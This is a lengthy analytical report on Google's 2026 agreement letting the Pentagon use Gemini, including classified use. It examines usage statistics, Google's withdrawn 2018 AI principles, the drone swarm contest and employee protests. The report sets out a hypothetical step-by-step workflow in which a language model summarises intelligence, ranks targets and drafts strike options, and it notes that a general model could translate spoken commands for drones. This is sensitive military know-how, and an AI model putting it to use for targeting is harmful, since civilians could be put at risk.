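The eight companies partly depend on one another. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle run large clouds. OpenAI and Reflection mainly make models, which need servers to run on. NVIDIA makes the chips that most of the industry uses. If two models run in the same cloud, a failure there can stop both.

As a hypothetical example, if two models each failed on one day in 100 for unrelated reasons, both would be down on about one day in 10,000. If they ran in the same cloud, and that cloud failed on one day in 200, both would be down on at least one day in 200, which is at least fifty times as often.

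Google's deal diversifies the Pentagon's suppliers more than most, because Google can supply the model, the cloud and the chips. If Gemini runs on Google's own systems, a failure at Amazon or Microsoft would probably not affect it. But if the Pentagon had a dispute with Google, it could lose a model and a host together.

Michael has partly answered this concern. He said the Pentagon had deliberately signed up "infrastructure companies like Microsoft and AWS" as well as model makers, to get "diversity of supply". Having several clouds to choose from would help with an outage only if the Pentagon kept working copies of the same model in more than one of them, and the public doesn't know whether it does.

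Officials have said less about the military's dependence on Palantir. Maven made it easier to replace Claude because Palantir's software sits between the users and the models. But the military depends more on Palantir as Palantir makes models easier to change, and replacing Maven would presumably be much harder than replacing any of the models in it.

### Whether the dispute came first

There is decent evidence for the sceptical view that the Pentagon needed new suppliers because it had quarrelled with Anthropic, and called this diversification afterwards. The official who spoke to Axios in February said that if the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, "there'll have to be an orderly replacement". Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) reports that in May Michael described the new agreements as a "counterstatement" to the conflict.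 So the agreements were partly a political message that other large technology companies were willing to work with the military.

The Pentagon also tolerated relying on one supplier when that supplier was Google. Gemini appears to have been the only model on GenAI.mil from the portal's launch in December 2025 until 31 August 2026, when Grok and ChatGPT joined it. Stanley warned about overreliance on one vendor roughly halfway through that period. This suggests that the Pentagon saw less urgency in using several suppliers when none was causing trouble. It wasn't hypocritical, because the portal's unclassified office work is less critical than military operations and the Pentagon had long planned to add the other models.

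However, the Pentagon gave contracts to four AI companies in July 2025, before the dispute with Anthropic began that autumn. Michael has also said that dependence on Claude worried him in itself. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) describes his account of defence leaders realising that Anthropic was indispensable and that they might lose access. He gave this account in March, after the break, so it is weaker evidence than the contracts. The Pentagon most likely already wanted several suppliers, and the dispute determined how quickly it got them. The dispute also created openings for small defence AI companies, which were suddenly getting calls from generals and investors in April, according to *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026).

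If the Pentagon had only wanted a variety of suppliers, it would have added Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok and kept Claude. Instead, it excluded Anthropic altogether, arguing that a supplier willing to enforce its own limits is a risk to national security systems. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in September. But the risk is much smaller once other models are in place, because the Pentagon could use them for work that Claude's terms ruled out.

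## What the military is known to use Gemini for

Most of what the public knows about the military's use of Gemini concerns unclassified office work, which the Pentagon and Google have described in some detail. Both have confirmed that the Pentagon is allowed to use Gemini on classified networks, but neither has announced any specific task it does there. Claims that Gemini helps to plan missions or choose targets are based mostly on what those networks are used for.

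### Office work on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil went live on 9 December 2025 with a pop-up on staff computers that read "I want YOU to use AI". People in at least one senior Army official's office found this so abrupt that they wondered whether someone had hacked them, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. They relaxed when they saw a memo from Hegseth, who expected everyone in the department to log in and start using AI immediately.

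Other companies' models were supposed to follow quickly, as the title of Nextgov's *More AI tools coming in days or weeks, Pentagon R&D chief says* (2025) suggests, but GenAI.mil did not add ChatGPT and Grok until 31 August 2026. Its figures up to that date are therefore essentially figures for Gemini. Later figures cover three companies' models, so they can't show how much of the work is done with Gemini.

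Most of the known uses are paperwork. *Gemini for Government*, a March post from Google (Kelly, 2026), lists first drafts of white papers, summaries of long documents and briefing materials for leaders. In June, the CDAO began moving GAMECHANGER, its search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, onto the portal, starting with Gemini (CDAO, 2026).

Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reports more specific examples from the Pentagon's data office. Someone at Navy Recruiting Command used Gemini to build a database of personnel and accounts in three months instead of several years. A laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency used it to draft statements of work, which tell a contractor what to deliver, in hours instead of weeks. That helped the laboratory get $1 million in last-minute funding. The examples are specific enough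 to be believable, though officials presumably picked their best ones.

On 10 March, Google added Agent Designer, which lets staff build Gemini agents by describing them in ordinary language. Google gave modest examples, such as preparing reading material for a meeting, listing the action items from a call or drafting a colleague's award nomination.

A Pentagon official said staff had built 100,000 agents by 23 April, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Two months later CDAO wrote of "hundreds of thousands", while Cameron Stanley, who runs that office, said "more than 100,000" within the same week, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). The totals are a weak measure of use, because building an agent takes a few minutes and many people will make one out of curiosity and never open it again.

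### Whether 1.5 million people use it every day

On 12 June, Emil Michael told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were "using AI every day", according to the institute's transcript, *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). Some coverage took him literally, including Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026). DefenseScoop's headline, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), was more careful and didn't mention daily use.

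The figure is almost certainly a running total of everyone who has ever used the portal, because it fits the series of totals that officials gave before and after.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | Wording | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early January | 1 million | Users within a month of launch | Nextgov |
| Early February | 1.1 million | "Unique users" to date | DefenseScoop |
| 23 April | 1.2 million | "Discrete users" | DefenseScoop |
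| 12 June | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" | Hudson Institute |
| 26 June | 1.6 million | Personnel who "have used" it | CDAO |
| 30 June | 1.7 million | Users | Edwards |
| 31 August | 1.7 million | Users | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

The number of prompts also casts doubt on the figure of 1.5 million daily users. By 22 May, the portal had 1.3 million users and had processed more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 350,000 prompts a day since the launch, which would mean an average of only 350,000 daily users even if nobody sent more than one prompt a day. Use may have been heavier by June, but it would have had to more than quadruple in a few weeks to reach 1.5 million. Spread over all 1.3 million users, 57 million prompts come to slightly less than two per person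 per week.

Michael's starting figure of 80,000 AI users in the department in December also exaggerates the growth. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, explains that those 80,000 were people using commercial AI tools. About 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT, an older chatbot that the Pentagon shut down on 31 December, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from SOAA, an advocacy group for special operations forces. Many early users of GenAI.mil were probably switching from another chatbot.

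Still, a million users in a month is impressive, and half of them came in the first week. Growth then slowed, and the published total didn't change between the end of June and the end of August. The number of users may have been close to its limit. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in Michael's directorate, noted in April that the department employs many mechanics, who don't sit at a computer all day.

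Officials disagree about how voluntary the growth has been. Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, called it "organic", but Glassman said leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. One official told Vincent in September that staff had to run work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office, a rule that adds users whether or not the tool helps them.

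### Hours saved, and how anyone would know

Stanley told CNBC in April that Gemini was saving "literally thousands of man hours on a weekly basis", as quoted in ChatAI's *DOD Expands Google AI Partnership for Classified Work Amid Anthropic Dispute*. The article doesn't explain how anyone measured the time saved. Glassman had said a few days earlier that there wouldn't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains. He compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with Microsoft Word.

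Thousands of hours is a small saving for a platform of this size. If Gemini saved 5,000 hours a week across 1.3 million users, each would save about 14 seconds a week. Stanley was probably thinking of a few successful projects or speaking loosely.

The reports that Congress requires could account for the whole figure. They are Michael's favourite example, and he said AI could cut 200 hours of staff time on them to five. The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, according to Rogelberg. If Gemini saved 195 hours on each of that many reports, it would save 273,000 hours a year, or about 5,250 a week. But Michael was describing what someone could do with the tool, not the results of a study, and he didn't say whether the five hours included checking the draft for invented facts.

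There is even less evidence about quality. Glassman said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil for a congressional report and called it the best they had written in five years. He didn't identify the report, so outsiders can't compare it with the earlier ones. Rogelberg concluded that it was still unclear whether the work was any good. The Pentagon didn't respond to her request for comment.

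In December, some users told reporters that they had received no training, and one defence official thought NIPRGPT could do more than the new portal. By June, 50,000 people, roughly 3 percent of users, had signed up for training, and there was a waiting list. Michael described an hour-long session with Google.

An official complained to Vincent in September about being unable to build agents, although Google had launched Agent Designer on the portal six months earlier. The official may not have known about it, or may have meant agents that can act inside email and other software, which are much more useful than agents that only work in a chat window. The complaints suggest that the Pentagon is getting only part of the benefit, but they don't contradict Stanley, because Gemini can save people time even if better-connected tools would let them do much more.

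### What is confirmed about classified work

The confirmed facts about classified use are mostly about what the military is allowed to do. Axios wrote in April that Gemini "can now be used for classified settings", which doesn't show that anyone had started using it there. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with security clearances, wrote in its coverage of the deal that week that it "isn't clear" how the military might use Gemini.

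Shyam Sankar said in October that Google's models were among those replacing Claude. This is better evidence of actual use, and it suggests classified users had access to Gemini by then. But he didn't say what they did with it, and it's unclear from his remark whether Gemini runs in Maven Smart System or only elsewhere in the department.

People who use Gemini for classified work probably don't reach it through GenAI.mil. Stanley said on 30 June that the department was still "looking at" extending the portal to higher classification levels. Edwards reported, citing Defense One, that the portal already hosted models from several companies at Impact Levels 6 and 7. This looks like a confusion with the agreements of 1 May, since ChatGPT wasn't added to the portal until two months later, and only for unclassified work.

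In its story on the deal, Reuters wrote that classified networks handle "a wide range of sensitive work, including mission planning and weapons targeting". That sentence describes the networks, and it would have been true years before any language model ran on them. Reuters did not report that Gemini had planned a mission or helped with a target, though much of the talk about Gemini and targeting seems to come from this sentence.

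Gemini could also do more routine classified work on the same networks. For example, one feature of Maven uses a language model to search disclosure rules, which helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies.

### Programmes that might use Gemini

In his September remarks on Maven, Michael praised ChatGPT and Grok but not Gemini. This is weak evidence that Gemini wasn't prominent there, since he could easily have mentioned it. But he was answering reporters' questions, not going through a list of models.

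Michael had been more positive in March, about seven weeks before Google signed. He said Gemini had advantages for "robotics and things like that" because Google owns YouTube and Nest cameras, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. He was describing what the model might be good at. After the May agreements, CSIS wrote that it was still unclear which of the new companies' models, if any, would be added to Maven.

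Even if Gemini were confirmed to be part of Maven, that wouldn't mean it was involved in strikes. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that officials now also use the system for logistics, force readiness and budget data, so a model in Maven could be counting spare parts rather than helping to select targets.

Other projects could use Gemini, but the public descriptions don't name a model. In late June, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to shorten the time between discovering intelligence and a commander's decision, including decisions about targeting. Michael has said he wants AI to help write the orders for a conflict in an hour, which now takes weeks, and to flag anomalies in 50 years of satellite images. The Pentagon is about to test an Air Force system that would help decide how secret a document is. The Pentagon did not immediately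 answer when reporters asked which models the system would use (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

Reports about AI in the war with Iran mostly concern other models. The head of US Central Command, Admiral Bradley Cooper, said in March that AI tools were sifting huge amounts of data so that people could decide what to strike. Google signed its classified agreement only after a ceasefire was in place. Until then, the language model in Maven had been Claude.

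The Army's own chatbot, CamoGPT, can already process information on the military's secret-level network, according to SOAA. So a report that officers are asking "an AI" about classified documents might not be about Gemini.

### How a language model could enter a targeting process

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, image-recognition software finds possible targets in satellite or drone video and draws a yellow box around each. A user selects a target, compares the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one program. CSIS reports that Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

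A language model works mainly with text, unlike the software that draws the boxes. It can answer questions about the material and look for patterns in thousands of detections. The steps below use an invented search for a mobile missile launcher to show how the military could use a model such as Gemini. They do not describe anything the military has reported doing with Gemini.

1. Image-recognition software marks 60 vehicles in drone footage that might be launchers. The language model isn't needed yet.
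2. The model reads 400 overnight reports, such as intercepted calls and notes from informants, and summarises what they contain about those vehicles.
3. It ranks the 60 leads by how well the reports support each one and suggests which ones analysts should examine first.
4. An analyst studies the images and original reports for the top leads and decides whether each is really a launcher. Military lawyers and planners check what else is nearby.
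5. The model drafts three options for a strike, each with a weapon, a time and an estimate of the danger to civilians.
6. A commander picks an option, asks for another or calls it off.
7. After the strike, the model compares new reports with the old ones and drafts an assessment of what was hit.

People make the formal decisions in steps 4 and 6, so this process would keep a human in the loop by the usual definition. The model still has a lot of influence, because by step 4 it has already determined much of what the analyst looks at. If it left an important detail out of one summary in every hundred, 400 reports would produce four omissions, and one might be that a family has been sheltering beside a vehicle. The summaries are meant to save the analyst from reading the original reports, but the analyst could find that detail only by reading the original.

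To reduce this risk, the system could link each sentence of a summary to its source, and analysts could read a random sample of the originals in full. These checks would use up some of the time the model saved, but probably not most of it.

An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the military, said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS cites this estimate from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* but doesn't explain how it was calculated. A somewhat firmer assessment, of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, found that about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Neither figure comes from using Gemini on a classified network, so they don't measure how well it would do the same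 work.

In June, Michael described a much smaller role for AI. He said that a specialist group develops target lists "independently of AI", and that AI then helps to choose when to strike, based on the weather and the location of American and allied forces. If that were all, a language model would be used only at step 5. His account seems inconsistent with demonstrations in which a user picks a target that software has detected. He may have meant the formal lists that planners prepare in advance, not targets that appear during a battle, or he may have been thinking only of language models. He also said that the military was starting with simpler uses and would move on to more advanced ones.

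Even the smaller role can affect how many civilians are in danger. If a model recommends striking an apartment building at 2 a.m. because aircraft are available and the sky is clear, the strike would hit when most of the residents are asleep inside. The commander can reject that time, but only if someone thinks to check whether residents will be home.

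## From Project Maven to classified Gemini

Google signed the April 2026 agreement eight years after it decided to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 it also published a list of uses of AI that it would not pursue, including weapons. It removed the list in 2025, almost fifteen months before it signed the agreement, in a public revision that didn't mention the list. Google DeepMind also signed a separate pledge on autonomous weapons in 2018 and appears never to have withdrawn it. This history doesn't quite fit the critics' frequent charge that Google broke a promise, or the statement by Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, that nothing about the company's principles changed.

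A company can name uses it will refuse, or promise to weigh each project's benefits against its harms. Suppose an allied government asks Google for software to guide a missile. Under a rule against weapons, Google would refuse, however good the cause, but if it weighed benefits against harms, it might agree after considering who would fire the missile, at whom, and what would happen without it.

Outsiders can fairly easily check whether a company followed a rule, because they mostly need to know what it sold. Showing that a company used poor judgment is much harder, because that depends on what its managers expected at the time. But a rule can forbid things that it shouldn't, such as missile defence.

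### DeepMind's condition and the Maven revolt

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, the terms reportedly kept DeepMind's technology out of military use. Hassabis told Wired in 2015 that the restriction covered military and surveillance applications, according to The Verge News. Transformer quotes a version under which "no technology coming out of DeepMind" would serve military or intelligence purposes. Read literally, that version would forbid military staff from using Gemini to draft award nominations, which they can now do.

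Neither company has published the terms, and it isn't clear when they stopped applying. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) reminded Hassabis of the condition and said that the American and Israeli militaries were now buying DeepMind's technology. Hassabis disputed neither point, but he denied having compromised and said the world had become "a much more dangerous place". So the condition probably existed and has lapsed. It was a weak safeguard because Google controlled both sides of the agreement once it owned DeepMind.

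The condition covered only DeepMind, so the rest of Google could take military work. Google's Maven contract was worth a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. The company's software helped identify objects in drone video, which the military used to choose targets. TechSpot reported that more than 4,600 employees signed a petition against the contract and at least 13 resigned. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) put the resignations in the dozens. Around the start of June 2018, Google announced it would not renew the contract.

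After Google left Project Maven, Palantir took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Maven hadn't broken any published Google rule on military AI, because the company had none at the time. Google wrote one largely because of the revolt over Maven.

### The list of June 2018

On 7 June 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven objectives for the company's AI and four kinds of application that it would not "design or deploy". Google called its principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Companies normally use weaker language for their values, which is a good reason to treat the list as a commitment.

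The list ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A project that avoided these uses could still be rejected under the remaining item, which covered technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

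Kelleher's headline called the pledge vague, a fair description of phrases such as "internationally accepted norms". SpaceWar's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported that day that Google would keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The pledge would have allowed most of the paperwork that Gemini now does for the Pentagon. Google also expressed "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", and another version of the list, in its *AI Principles*, warned that the list might change.

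Irina Raicu, who directs internet ethics at Santa Clara University, pointed out a problem that the list left open. In the university's *Google CEO* (2018), she said that people, including the military, may repurpose AI built for something else, and asked what responsibility a developer still has after releasing a product. Her question matters much more for Gemini than it did for Maven, whose purpose was known.

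In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said publicly that it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles, and that parts of the contract were beyond its government certifications. The withdrawal is only moderate evidence that the principles could influence Google's decisions, since it might have lost anyway without the required certifications.

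### The pledge against autonomous weapons

Six weeks after Google published its list, the Future of Life Institute (2018), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, announced a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed. The institute named Google DeepMind and Hassabis among the signatories, but not Google as a whole. DeepMind's other two founders also signed, according to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018).

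Fortune (2018) reported that the pledge's signatories agreed nobody should leave "the decision to take a human life" to a machine. They promised to "neither participate in nor support" making, trading or using weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The pledge contained no exception for weapons with appropriate oversight.

The reported clause in Google's Pentagon contract is looser than the pledge, because an operator with a stop button might be enough to satisfy it. If the operator never presses the button, a drone that picks its own targets kills without human intervention, which the pledge opposes. Google's public statement that it opposes autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight" is looser in the same way.

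Whether DeepMind has broken its pledge depends mainly on what "support" means. No public evidence shows Gemini in an autonomous weapon, and a company doesn't normally support everything customers do with a general product, such as when an army plans attacks on laptops it bought. But DeepMind builds Gemini knowing that the Pentagon wants autonomous weapons and has no firm duty to keep Gemini out of them. The pledge is hard to reconcile with those terms, even if nobody can point to a breach. DeepMind could resolve some of the uncertainty by saying whether it still considers itself bound by the pledge.

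### Defence work while the list was in force

Google returned to large defence contracts well before it changed its principles. In 2021 it took on Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government that also serves the country's military. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, an engineer who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, began to question her role there after learning about Nimbus. In December 2022 Google won a share of the $9 billion contract that replaced JEDI.

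These contracts didn't clearly break the 2018 list. A cloud provider rents out storage and computing power, which customers use for payroll as well as for war, so injuring people isn't the service's main purpose. Under the principles, Google's reviewers were also supposed to consider whether the company was "providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for customers, or developing custom solutions". In practice, the list restricted Google most when it built something for a particular military task, and less as it sold more general tools.

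### The revision of 4 February 2025

Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, announced the change near the end of a long post about the company's yearly report on responsible AI. The table compares the 2018 text with its replacement, *Our AI Principles*.

| Subject | 2018 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No technologies whose main purpose is to injure people | Not mentioned |
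| Surveillance | None that violates "internationally accepted norms" | Not mentioned |
| International law and human rights | No technologies whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight and due diligence "to align with" them |
| Benefits and harms | Benefits must "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks | Benefits must "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks |
| People's role | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |

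Google made the change publicly but wasn't candid about it. It added a note to the 2018 post saying it had updated the principles, and it published the new ones in full. But in Google's *Responsible AI*, Hassabis and Manyika never mention removing a list of forbidden uses, so readers had to compare the old and new principles to see what was missing. When AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that didn't mention the old promises either, Fortune (2025) reported.

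Google did not break its list by signing, since the list was gone by April 2026. Even if the list had still applied, it might not have stopped Google from selling Gemini to the Pentagon, because a general-purpose model isn't mainly for injuring people. But a clause allowing any lawful use would have been much harder to reconcile with it. The list covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure, and a targeting program that runs on Gemini could count as such an implementation. Google could have answered that someone else built the program, but it would still have had a strong reason to demand a binding exception for weapons, and its critics could have held it to a clear text.

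The current principles could also conflict with the contract. They refer to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", whereas the Pentagon will go by what its own lawyers consider lawful. The two standards can differ, as they arguably did over the strikes on boats off Venezuela. If the Pentagon used Gemini in a similar operation, the contract would permit it, and Google would have to explain how that use fitted its principles.

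### Google's reasons for the change

Hassabis and Manyika argued that AI had changed greatly since 2018. Billions of people were using it, and the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published frameworks for managing it. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They said Google would keep weighing each project's benefits against its risks, and would consider whether the project needed custom research or relied on widely available technology.

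In Paris a week or so later, Hassabis told Axios that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that companies such as Google had a duty to help where they were especially capable (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). He also said that much of the technology had become a commodity because many models, including open ones, were now available. He said that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but that some countries were building them.

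The threat to democracies is a good reason for Google to work with their armed forces, and perhaps to help them with some weapons, such as air defences. It is a much weaker reason for removing the limit on surveillance. Surveillance that violates international norms is hard to reconcile with defending democratic values, and Google could have kept that limit while rewriting the one on weapons. The 2018 principles already allowed Google to work on cyber defence, which Hassabis often gives as an example.

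His point about commodities is right for simple tasks. If an army can download a decent model for free, Google's refusal to summarise its documents makes little difference. But the Pentagon spent months negotiating for Gemini, and officials wanted the newest closed models as well as open ones, so they evidently didn't think the two were interchangeable. In 2018, Google told reviewers to consider whether a technology was unique or generally available. Availability could count in a project's favour when they weighed it, but couldn't override the list.

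The new international frameworks are the least convincing reason, because they mostly help organisations identify and manage risks and don't settle which weapons a company should refuse to build.

### Whether nothing had changed

In February 2025 Hassabis told Axios, "Our values and our intent has not changed." In April he went further and told Perrigo, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said the fundamental requirement had always been that benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

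He is right that the weighing was there from the start, since it appears twice in the 2018 text. But at that time it applied only to projects the list didn't exclude. Under the 2018 principles, Google would have refused outright to build a program whose main purpose was to choose people for the military to attack. Now it may build one if it expects enough benefit. The range of permitted projects has grown, even if Google never approves one like this.

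Writing in Transformer, Alex Turner, the researcher who resigned over the deal, compares Hassabis's April statement with the deleted prohibitions, and the comparison is damaging. The February version is easier to defend, because people can drop a rule when circumstances change and still care about the same things. But employees and customers can't inspect a company's intentions, and the list had given them something they could check.

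Google has since used this weighing of benefits against risks as its working standard. At a staff meeting in January 2026, Tom Lue, DeepMind's vice president of global affairs, said the company had a "robust process" for evaluating defence partnerships. He said the guiding question was whether "the benefits substantially exceed the risks", according to Claw Times, which summarised Business Insider's report of a recording. Hassabis said he was "very comfortable" with the approach. The two men gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples.

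### The drone swarm contest

At about the same time, Google was competing in a Pentagon contest that offered $100 million in prizes for technology to let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. The Pentagon selected Google's entry, among others, but on 11 February Google told the government it was dropping out. *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records Bloomberg had seen.

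Google gave the Pentagon a different reason, a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson later said the company had reviewed the project and "decided not to pursue a bid", although it had already submitted one. The spokesperson didn't address questions about an ethics review, according to *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, UAS Vision's reprint of a Bloomberg story.

The ethics review is the more convincing explanation, though the records show only that it came before the withdrawal. Google had just done well in the contest, and several employees working on the entry were disappointed to leave. A company of its size could surely have staffed a six-month project. If the review was decisive, Google's process can stop a military project without a list of forbidden uses, even after a team has submitted a bid.

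Anthropic's behaviour in the same contest complicates the case for lists. The company had a firm limit on lethal autonomous warfare, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that it still submitted a proposal. Anthropic judged that its entry didn't cross its red lines and would help people develop and test the technology, but the Pentagon did not select it. The company that weighed each case, by contrast, withdrew. A fixed rule stops only the uses it covers, and people inside a company can interpret it generously.

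Google withdrew from the contest almost eleven weeks before it signed the classified deal, but news of the two events came out together. Some accounts treat them as a single decision, and The Next Web's headline puts both on the same day.

### Why a review can miss later uses of Gemini

The drone contest was easy to assess because the Pentagon had described what it wanted. Later stages called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and then "launch to termination". A reviewer reading this would know who the customer was, what the software would do and roughly how it could hurt people before Google's engineers had built much.

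A contract that allows any lawful use of Gemini gives reviewers very little information about how the model will be used. The Pentagon might use it to write training manuals, translate radio messages or rank targets, and can add new uses after the review. Reviewers can guess at the likely uses, but they have to give one answer for all of them.

Judging a contract as a whole can allow uses that would be rejected on their own. In a hypothetical contract, the military plans 1,000 tasks for a model. Reviewers expect 995 of them, such as summarising reports, to do one unit of good each. They expect the other five, such as picking people to attack with little checking, to do 50 units of harm each. The whole contract would do 995 units of good and 250 of harm, about four to one, so its benefits substantially outweigh its risks. If the reviewers judged each task separately, they would approve 995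 and reject five.

Google's published process relies heavily on reviews before launch. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a forum at DeepMind approves new models and how the applications Google builds with them go through further reviews. If a military contractor builds a targeting application on Gemini, Google hasn't launched anything, so there is no obvious point when these reviews would happen. The report also describes monitoring Google's consumer products for signs of misuse after launch, but on an isolated classified network, Google may not see the use at all.

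The Pentagon could therefore try to build something close to what Google declined to build. Part of the contest involved turning a spoken command such as "left" into digital instructions for drones. A general-purpose model can already do much of that if a programmer gives it a description of the drones' controls and some examples. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are too slow and too large to run on a drone, but a commander's words could go through a server on the ground first. The reported clause on autonomous weapons would discourage some versions of this but wouldn't firmly prevent any.

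Google's distinction between custom work and general access still has some value. In April its spokesperson stressed that Google was providing access, not developing "bespoke models" for the Pentagon. A drone project would probably take longer and work less well without Google's engineers, so The Next Web goes a little too far in suggesting that the distinction may be meaningless on a classified network. However, Google has also reportedly agreed to adjust Gemini's safety settings on request, and the more it adjusts them, the closer Gemini comes to being a custom product.

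General access can even be more dangerous than a purpose-built targeting system, which its maker would normally test on targeting. The researcher who spoke to Nolan saw "huge risks" in military use of Gemini because Google hasn't specifically trained or evaluated its models for such purposes. Google avoids building a weapon by selling the general model, but the military may then use that model for targeting even though Google never tested it for that.

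A review could deal with this better by judging the contract's terms as well as its likely uses. Google's reviewers could start from projects the company has refused, such as the drone swarm, and ask whether the contract would let the customer do the same thing with Gemini. If so, Google could ask for a binding exclusion. It couldn't reasonably do this for every product, since soldiers also plan operations with maps and email, and a supplier that tried to exclude every harmful use would sell almost nothing. The case for an exclusion is stronger with Gemini because it can do much of the analysis itself.

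The Pentagon would probably have rejected such an exclusion, as it rejected Anthropic's. Google's reviewers would then have had to decide whether the contract was worth signing without it. Google hasn't said whether they considered this, or whether the people who assessed the drone contest also assessed the classified agreement.

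## The employees' case against the deal and Google's answer

Many of the people who build Gemini opposed the classified deal because they expected never to learn what the military did with their work. On the day in April that Google signed the deal, hundreds of them asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. This was a much stricter limit than any Google is known to have sought in the negotiations.

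### Three protests before the signing

In late February, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse the same demands. Around the same time, Alex Turner wrote a private petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. A few friends helped him gather signatures, and he says about 250 people at DeepMind and in Google's research division signed it within a day or two.

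Turner based the petition's requests on Anthropic's two limits, so on surveillance it asked only that Americans be protected. He later regretted this, because he thinks people shouldn't concede part of what they want before bargaining starts. It was also an odd limit for employees of a laboratory based in London. Dean signed the court brief supporting Anthropic in March, but Turner doubts that Dean ever threatened to resign over Google's own deal.

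The largest protest was a letter that employees sent to Pichai on 27 April. News reports give different numbers of signatures, probably because people were still signing. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* gives more than 560, The Next Web more than 580, and AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) more than 600. News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon* reports that The Washington Post saw a copy with over 600 names. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the total was around a thousand by early May. Any count of just over 700 presumably dates from the days in between.

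The signers came from DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions, and more than 20 were directors, senior directors or vice presidents. Quartz (2026) reported that they asked Google to refuse all classified work, disclose its existing Pentagon contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees.

The employees had little time to change anyone's mind. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) appeared at 12:10 p.m. in Washington, and Google signed at 4 p.m. If the signing time was also Washington time, Pichai would have had to stop a nearly finished deal within four hours of the first reports.

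### The argument for refusing all classified work

The employees wrote that their "proximity to this technology" gave them a responsibility to prevent its most dangerous uses, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some classified uses of Gemini would be seriously harmful.
2. Google would not know about those uses and could not stop them.
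3. Google can therefore be sure of taking no part in them only if it refuses all classified work.

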